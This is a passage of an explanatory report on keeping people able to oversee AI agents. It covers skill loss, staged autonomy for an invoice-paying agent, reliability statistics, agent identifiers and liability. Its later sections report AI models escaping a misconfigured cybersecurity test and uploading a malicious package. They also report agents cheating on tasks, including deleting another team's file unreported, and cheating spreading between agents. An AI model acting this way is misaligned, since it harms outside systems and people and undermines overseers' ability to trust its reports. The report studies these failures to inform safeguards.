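The Norwegian doctors therefore neither lost nor gained measurable skill. The software hardly changed the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial could also have missed a small decline, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that skill loss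 is a real possibility for experienced doctors, but they don't establish that it happens.

### Skills that never form

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. One group could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

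In a study done at Anthropic, the company reports, programmers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and worked out how to fix them.

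How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
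| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Programmers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more however they used the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and Shen and Tamkin expect today's agents to harm learning more, because people no longer have to think about what to ask.

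*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower growth in skill. This pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite contests that ban AI. The study attributes the difference to the contests selecting people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. A test without AI can show which programmers are able to do the work alone, even when they produce the same work with AI.

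*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, but not whether beginners are acquiring any. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. This is a problem for the hope that integration gives society time to adapt, because a country could record millions of hours of practice with AI tools during its lead time and still not know whether its people had become better or worse at supervising AI.

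### What expertise still adds

People still work much better with AI agents when they know the subject. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task and judge whether the session had succeeded. A success counted as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests. In a comparison of sessions of the same kind, value and month, novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent.

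Expertise also helped when things went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of these sessions, while everyone else did so in 5 to 7 per cent. Bainbridge wrote about this situation, in which the machine has failed and a person has to recover.

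Expertise in the subject mattered, but being a programmer by profession added little. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30 per cent of sessions, compared with about 26 per cent for everyone else. An accountant who knows which rules a reconciliation program must follow can direct an agent well without being able to write the program. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, which is encouraging for employers because basic competence costs far less to teach than mastery.

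The same kind of model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but the advantage of knowing the subject is plausible and agrees with the bird and hotel results.

Experts also seem to concentrate their effort on the requests that most need it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat.

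### Remedies and their costs

One way to reduce automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other designs that force people to think, such as a delay before the AI's suggestion appears. In a task of choosing healthier ingredients for meals, people were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion with only an explanation. However, people least liked the designs that helped them most.

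Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer takes about as long as doing the job without AI, so a firm that required this for every case would lose most of the time it hoped to save. The firm could require it for a sample of cases instead. If the building firm's clerk judged two of her forty weekly invoices before seeing the software's answer, she would keep some of her skill while losing little time. The firm would also learn how accurate she is without the software, which it needs to know to decide whether her review helps.

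Showing how uncertain the AI is takes much less effort, but it has helped less than its supporters hoped. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly affected how well human-AI pairs performed. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this is a correlation across very different experiments. Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding which cases a person sees, as in the example with 200 uncertain cases. That works only if the system's errors are mostly among the cases it is unsure about. A reviewer who sees only those cases will never catch errors in the cases the system was confident about, so she also needs a random sample of them.

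Dividing the work has better support. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 review that pairs came closer to synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this too is a correlation. In most of the experiments they reviewed, the AI and the person each made the whole decision and the person had the last word. That arrangement did badly when the AI was better than the person.

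People can also learn when to override an AI system. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, mostly at MIT, used software to find the kinds of image an AI tended to get wrong, then taught people to recognize them through examples with feedback. When the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, this training raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by about five percentage points. It did not help in a second task, answering questions about images. The training also goes out of date, since a new model makes different mistakes. Each time a software company updates its model, its customers have to find the new weak points and retrain their staff.

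A reviewer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them. Airport security deals with this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. A firm could plant altered invoices in the same way. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The firm should therefore tell its clerk that some invoices are tests.

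Bainbridge recommended that people practice emergency skills without the machine, either by taking manual control for a short period in every shift or by using a simulator. She thought training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen failure. Airlines use simulators extensively, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often.

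Employers lose more work to such practice as AI improves. With the time savings that American workers report, a clerk who spends four hours a week working without AI gives up about an hour and a half of work. If AI made her three times as fast, she would give up eight hours of work in the same four hours. METR's pilot suggests that for some tasks a single change of model can nearly double a person's speed, so employers will be tempted to cut practice soon after introducing it.

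Workers may not want to work without AI either. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR had to redesign a study of programmers' productivity partly because a growing number refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The study had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Others agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it, and in the second pilot about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings.

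Making AI slightly harder to access might work better than a ban. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who found the puzzles hard may have been the ones who asked, so this doesn't prove that making help harder to get would have taught them more. But a small obstacle, such as having to write down a first attempt, is easy to try.

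### Whether review survives better models

As in chess, a person who does not improve becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the system in the earlier example improves until it is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the same reviewer corrects 20 errors but overturns about 63 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95 to about 91 per cent. To improve accuracy, she would have to overturn fewer than 20 of the 950 right answers.

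People still have plenty to correct in work that requires judgement, as Hong found at Epoch AI. Going by the bird experiment, a person who is better than the AI at the task should improve the result. The same firm might therefore drop human review for matching invoices but keep it for choosing suppliers.

An organisation can find out which situation it is in by keeping the AI's original answer, the reviewer's change and, for a sample of cases, the correct answer as later established by someone independent. It can then calculate how many errors each reviewer fixes and introduces. The sample has to be large enough to include some errors, which becomes expensive when the AI is wrong only once in a thousand cases. In some work, such as hiring, nobody ever learns the correct answer.

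Even where routine review no longer helps, somebody may have to take over when the system breaks down or faces a new kind of case. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Employers have to pay for this training while the software is working well, because it is too late to start once a serious failure happens. A manager who has seen no such failure for two years will find it hard to justify four hours of manual practice a week.

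## Technical conditions for giving AI agents more authority

When a clerk's review no longer improves the payments that software makes, a firm can adopt staged autonomy, which means widening an agent's authority in steps as evidence of its reliability accumulates. This lets the firm stop having her check every invoice without giving the software full control of the bank account. Claude Code users already loosen their supervision with experience, but mostly by habit. Under staged autonomy, someone decides in advance what evidence is enough for each step. The firm can also start with small payments and learn from them.

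### Three stages for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose the building firm moves its invoice software through three stages, with invented limits.

| | Drafts payments | Pays small sums after a delay | Pays freely with sampled checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read invoices and orders, fill in forms | Also schedule payments to suppliers on file | Also pay new suppliers once a person has confirmed the account number |
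| Spending limit | None needed | £200 a payment, £1,000 a day | £5,000 a payment, £20,000 a day |
| Log | Each draft and the clerk's corrections | Each payment, the documents behind it and the model version | The same, plus the results of sampled checks |
| Identity record | Its own login | Its own bank credential, linked to a named manager | The same, plus an identifier that banks and suppliers can check |
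| Stop control | The clerk rejects the draft | The clerk cancels a payment, or the manager revokes the credential | The same for unsent payments, plus an automatic halt if checks find too many mistakes |
| Reversal | Delete the draft | Cancel within one working day | Bank recall, refunds agreed with suppliers, insurance |
| Evidence for the next stage | About 600 checked drafts without a mistake | Records from many similar firms, tests with planted fraud, a rehearsed shutdown | No higher stage, but sampled checks must stay clean |

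The bank should enforce the spending limits, because a limit written only in the agent's instructions fails if the agent misreads or ignores them. In the second stage, the bank's daily limit caps the loss at £5,000 if the clerk forgets to check for a whole working week. The delay is one working day instead of 24 hours because a payment scheduled on Friday evening would otherwise leave on Saturday, when nobody is there to cancel it.

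The agent needs its own login so that an auditor can tell its payments from the clerk's. If it used her login, the log would show her name on every payment.

Mistakes get harder to reverse as the sums get larger. A wrong draft is easy to delete, but a bank often cannot recover money once a fraudster has moved it on. So in the third stage a person still confirms new account numbers, although the agent otherwise pays alone.

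Some working systems already follow this pattern. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. They can read files and edit the user's own directories without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit and anything they write outside those directories. The developers plan to remove the approval requirement for a type of action only when records of failures and repairs show that the agents can do it reliably without correction.

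*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets stricter rules for promotion than for demotion. An agent earns authority separately for each skill, and each promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person. If quality falls, the system withdraws the authority automatically. This makes sense for payments, because an unnecessary demotion wastes some of the clerk's time, while a mistaken promotion can lose the firm's money.

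### Reliability and average accuracy

Suppose two agents each get 90 per cent of invoices right. The first fails on every handwritten invoice, a tenth of the total, and never fails on the rest. The firm can send handwritten invoices to a clerk and let the agent pay the others. The second agent fails on a random tenth, so the clerk has to check every invoice. It may be a useful assistant, but it isn't ready to pay invoices without review.

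*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure this difference. It divides reliability into four parts. Consistency means the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness means it handles tool failures and reworded requests. Predictability means its stated confidence matches its results, and safety means its failures do limited harm.

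They measure the consistency of results with

C = average of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, and the average runs over all tasks. The agent that fails only on handwritten invoices scores 1, because p is always either 0 or 1. The agent that fails at random has a p of 0.9 on every invoice and scores 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one for general assistant tasks and one for customer service. They had each model attempt every task five times, and they also reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely in the general assistant tasks.

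The models coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded instructions. Their confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on the assistant tasks they got no better at telling which answers were wrong. This matters if a firm wants the agent to pass doubtful invoices to the clerk. In customer service, the newest models broke the rules less often, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

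The customer-service results rest on only 26 tasks, because the team dropped the rest over marking errors. Developers have since released stronger models. Consistency should also improve once accuracy is high enough, since an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.96 for consistency. But high accuracy does not limit the damage from the remaining 1 per cent, so the team leaves safety out of its overall score, where good average behaviour could hide a rare catastrophe.

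### How many clean payments are enough

Small error rates add up over long jobs. Suppose closing the month's accounts takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If its errors were independent, an agent would have to succeed at 99.99 per cent of steps to finish a 100-step task 99 per cent of the time. Real agents may do better because they can notice and fix some mistakes. Their errors may also cluster in a few runs, leaving more of the others free of errors. But clustering makes the bad runs worse, since an agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice format may get fifty payments wrong in one afternoon.

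The firm also has to work out how long a clean record it needs. Suppose the manager wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 goes wrong. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n clean payments in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The manager needs an n that makes this chance 5 per cent or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

That is about 3,000 payments without a failure, or 75 weeks at forty invoices a week. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 payments. An agent has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 payments, half the failure rate the manager allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of making 3,000 in a row without a failure.

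The standard should depend on the sums involved, because a check has to save more than it costs. If the clerk's check costs £1 and she catches every error, checking £200 payments is worthwhile only if more than 1 in 200 go wrong. About 600 clean drafts are enough to rule out an error rate that high, and the firm can collect them in 15 weeks. For £5,000 payments the threshold is 1 in 5,000, and ruling that out takes 15,000 clean drafts, or more than seven years.

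A small firm's own records can therefore justify the second stage but not the third. The firm could use evidence from its software maker, which would see 15,000 invoices in about two working days if it had a thousand similar customers. But those customers' invoices would have to resemble the firm's, and somebody would have to check the results.

Fraud is also rare among ordinary invoices, so a record of 15,000 clean payments may show almost nothing about how the agent handles an altered account number. The firm needs to test this with planted examples. Human reviewers miss errors too, so the firm should compare a sample of the clerk's approvals with what suppliers were owed.

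### When a new model resets the evidence

Seventy-five weeks is longer than most models stay current. If a significantly better model arrives every six months, the firm sees 1,040 payments from each, which is enough to show only that fewer than about 1 in 350 go wrong. Combining the records of three models would give a longer run, but it would assume that all three make the same kinds of mistake. A better average score doesn't guarantee this. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

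The firm could keep the old model, but only until the software maker withdraws it. Meanwhile, the firm's evidence would become outdated as suppliers changed their invoices and banks changed their systems.

A better approach is to keep several thousand old invoices with verified answers and test each new model on them before giving it access to the bank account. The test might take an afternoon. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, includes this kind of test. An agent keeps its level of autonomy for a type of task only while its scores stay above a threshold, and loses it automatically if a model upgrade makes the results worse.

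Old invoices cannot show how a new model will react to a new kind of fraud or to a supplier who answers its emails. The firm should therefore also go back a stage for a few weeks after each upgrade. If an update raises the error rate to 5 per cent, a clerk who checks two random payments out of forty has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake in the first week. If she checks all forty, the chance is 87 per cent.

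The firm can go back a stage only if it knows that the model has changed. The contract should therefore require notice of updates, and the log should record the model version used for each payment.

### Schemes for grading autonomy

Engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). ARC adopts five user roles from Feng and colleagues, ranging from operator to observer, and requires stricter controls as the user becomes less involved. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would state an agent's level of autonomy.

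Role names are easy to understand, but the same name can mean different things on different scales. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* has a level at which the AI is a consultant, working only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scale, the person is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A contract that allowed an agent to operate "at consultant level" could mean either arrangement.

Other schemes grade what the agent may do. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at level A1 can only analyse and propose, and one at A2 acts after a person approves. At A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also pass some of its authority to other agents. The building firm's second and third stages would both count as A3, although the agent can spend £1,000 a day in one and £20,000 in the other, so a level is of little use to an insurer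 without those limits.

*Soei* specifies the evidence required for each level of authority. An agent that only suggests code needs none, because a person applies every change. An agent that releases software unattended needs a signed record of where each product came from, a log that somebody can replay, and automatic withdrawal of its authority if results get worse.

Evaluators can also grade an agent's autonomy without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code that connects a language model to its tools on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take and how far its environment contains it. The other three concern oversight: how freely agents interact, how often they consult a person, and how well people can see what the agents are doing.

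Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight received the highest autonomy score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning the agents never consult the user. Overall agreement among the raters was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes the code harder to judge.

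Reading code takes little effort and carries no risk of an agent doing harm during the test. An inspector might find within an hour that the invoice software can pay unconfirmed accounts, which months of clean payments could fail to reveal. How often the model would make such payments depends on its behaviour and not on the code around it, so a firm also needs the payment record to learn that.

### Records that other organisations can check

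The firm can settle a dispute with its clerk using its own log, but a supplier's bank cannot see that log. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, roughly one session with one user. The ID would contain or link to information such as who runs the system, which tests it has passed and which incidents it has been involved in. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find the aircraft's maintenance history.

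To trust an ID, the bank must be able to confirm that nobody has altered it, that the stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work inside one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can look up. The building firm needs only a local identifier in the first two stages, but it needs a global one in the third, when its agent deals with many outsiders.

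In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose building shared infrastructure around agents, including IDs. They compare training a model to behave well with training drivers, and the infrastructure with traffic lights and emergency lanes. An agent's actions would be traceable to a person or company responsible for them. Websites could give agents a separate channel and close it in an emergency without shutting out human customers. Agents and people could report incidents, and rollback systems would undo an agent's mistakes.

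Some of these measures, such as a system that flags strange payments and a way to cancel them, help a firm even if no other company adopts them. An identifier is useful only once banks and suppliers recognise it. Certificates may not deserve the trust people put in them. The paper cites the privacy certifier TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which often failed to make the checks it advertised. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

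Rollbacks cannot undo physical harm, and a firm that can easily reverse payments may take less care over them. Chan and Wei's team suggests charging for the protection through insurance premiums or deductibles, so that a careless firm still bears some of the cost.

Standards for identifying and authorizing AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan for a project at NIST, the American standards agency. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would adapt existing login standards and look at logs that trace each action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent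 Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In April, *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered a delegation from start to finish.

The building firm can move its agent to the third stage by changing a setting, but it cannot create the identifiers that stage requires. In this case, shared infrastructure determines the adaptation time rather than the firm's own learning.

### Tests that reached real systems

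In 2026, AI companies discovered that some of their limits on agents had not worked. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched its records and reported three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth and published a fuller assessment.

All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were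 real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

The July report treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that they were not in a simulation, and had pursued the task recklessly. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' own accounts. An invoice agent's explanation of a payment is likewise weak evidence that the payment was right, so a log should also record what the agent saw and did.

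The incidents were difficult to find. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. A wider search covered 481 million and found no others as serious. The company had also never tested how its models would behave in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and has since added several more. Before each evaluation, testers must confirm that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. They must state limits as instructions instead of descriptions, because a description such as "You do not have internet access" does not restrict the model if it is false. Monitors watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond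 its scope.

The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents. Some monitors that review records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Newer models behave better, though not well enough. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

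These rates would greatly exaggerate the danger from an invoice agent, because the exercises told the models to attack computers and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally have. But a firm could easily make the testers' mistake by telling its agent that it cannot pay new suppliers and never checking whether the bank would allow such a payment.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also appear to complete a task when it has actually cheated. In December, the security company Gray Swan published figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, as the average share of runs across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

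| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the rates in everyday work are probably different, and the comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves. Cheating rates for Google's three models range from 8 to 63 per cent, so a firm that switches to another model from the same company to save money may lose most of the reliability it had established.

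Cheating also weakens the evidence for promoting an agent. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. An agent that seems able to do a difficult task may only have exploited a flaw in the test. Before a firm counts 600 clean drafts as evidence, someone should check how the agent produced a sample of them.

Testing agents one at a time can be misleading too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

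The arithmetic for clean payments assumes that failures are independent, but Vaid's results suggest that this is not true of agents that share their work. If the building firm used one agent to read invoices, another to match orders and a third to pay, 3,000 clean trials of each would not show that the three were safe together. The firm would have to test them as a team, and probably also remove rejected work from the records they share.

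## Institutions that prevent, absorb and repair harm

One of a building firm's payment agents will eventually pay a fraudster, however well the firm tests them. The harm this does depends partly on institutions outside the firm, such as its bank, its insurer and the courts. Bernardi and colleagues classify the actions these institutions can take by when they step in.

### Five stages of harm

In their account, harm from AI has five stages. A company develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. For example, a criminal might use a new model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff. The initial harm comes when he gets into the manufacturer's files. The wider effects may include deaths if he sells the files to a foreign government that copies a weapon.

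Limits on development and release act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the later stages "adaptation" and divide them into three kinds. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, for example by keeping the staff's contact details private. *Defence* stops the use from succeeding, for example by requiring a second employee to approve access to sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, for example by keeping misleading documents among the manufacturer's real ones so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought.

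Several moderate measures can together give strong protection, because each one reduces what the last one let through. The harm that remains is

H = N × D × (1 − a) × (1 − d) × (1 − r),

where N is the number of attempts, D is the damage each would do, and a, d and r are the shares that avoidance, defence and remedy remove. If penalties deter half of all invoice frauds, bank checks stop 80 per cent of the rest and recalls recover half the money, only 5 per cent of the harm remains. This assumes that the measures fail independently. A fraudster who has stolen the manager's login might get past the bank's check and block the recall as well.

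### When the decision-maker is an AI system

The framework is harder to apply when nobody intends harm. Bernardi and colleagues consider growing reliance on AI decision-makers, which resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Boards, ministries and armies let AI decide because it seems cheaper or better, and may then need AI to audit decisions that people can no longer follow. The initial harm occurs when AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can effectively oversee them, even if none has gone wrong yet. Later, a system that decides better than people on average may still make some far worse decisions, and people may lose the ability to decide for themselves.

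Avoidance would mean keeping AI out of certain decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. For defence, Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval of high-stakes decisions, auditing decisions before anyone acts on them, having testers try to fool the auditors, and protecting employees who report problems. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role.

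Australia lacked most of these safeguards when it automated a much simpler decision. In 2016 its welfare agency began automatically comparing people's benefits with their tax records, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Staff had checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system handled up to 20,000 a week. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and could receive a demand for repayment.

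Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method did not comply with the law, so the government could have avoided the harm. The agency then removed most of the human checking that would have been a defence against it. Tribunals ruled against individual debts, but the government did not appeal, and it did not change the system until late 2019. The remedy came to about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation.

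Human checks would probably have helped, because anyone who looked at a payslip could have seen the mistake. They help less once a system is better than its reviewers, so audits of past decisions and the ability to switch the system off become more important.

Since AI keeps changing, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. Society identifies and assesses the risks, compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked, which starts the next round. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. The first step draws on pre-release tests, usage data, incident records and reports of large training runs. In Australia, complaints and tribunal rulings supplied the information, but the cycle went no further for three years.

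### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over in April 1976. It removes names from the reports, looks for patterns and alerts the industry. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can demand evidence. Neither NASA nor the board can order an airline to change anything, so both depend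 on the regulator to act on what they find.

AI has nothing comparable. The latest attempt to change that is the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to sharing information and building early-warning systems. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, stages that the EU's AI Act may not cover.

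The Paris Call's wording on incidents is weak. The signatories "recognize the value" of timely reports about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They named nobody to receive the reports and set no deadline. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list, though *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) says others can still join.

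Outside investigators would also need access to a company's records. In July, METR set out the questions an investigation of a misaligned agent should answer and the access investigators might need, but METR has no legal power to demand that access.

Smaller failures are easier to miss than a plane crash. If an AI agent that handles invoices pays a fraudster, the firm may report it as ordinary fraud, and nobody learns that the same model made the same mistake at fifty other firms. Banks could find such patterns cheaply by adding a question to their fraud forms about whether software approved the payment.

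### Liability and insurance

Companies have more reason to act on reports of harm if they may have to pay for it. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

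Attorneys general can demand internal documents, and they can generally sue under existing consumer-protection law without waiting for a law about AI. Courts can then impose penalties or order changes to a product. But large cases can take years. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, and 46 states reached a joint settlement in November 1998. At that pace, the cases against OpenAI would end in late 2030, when the models that prompted them will be long out of date.

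Liability deters less when victims have trouble proving their case. A company that cares only about money takes a precaution if

q × S > c,

where S is the harm the precaution would prevent, q is the chance that victims would win compensation for it, and c is the precaution's cost. Suppose spending £2 million would prevent £10 million of harm, but victims would recover their losses only one time in ten. The company expects to save £1 million in damages, so it skips the precaution. Nor can a company pay out more than it owns, so a small developer has little financial reason to worry about the difference between a disaster that would bankrupt it and a far larger one.

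The EU is making it easier for victims to prove their case. Its revised product-liability law covers software and is due to apply from 9 December 2026, more than four years after the European Commission proposed it. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if proof would be excessively difficult. The law compensates individuals, so the building firm would still have to rely on its contract with the software maker, and that contract probably limits what it can claim.

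Insurers can act faster than courts because they can refuse to cover a firm that skips precautions. Before covering an AI agent, an insurer might require the firm to limit the agent's payments and rehearse shutting it down, and it might charge less after a year without claims. But to set a fair price, the insurer needs to know how often agents fail and whether many tend to fail at once.

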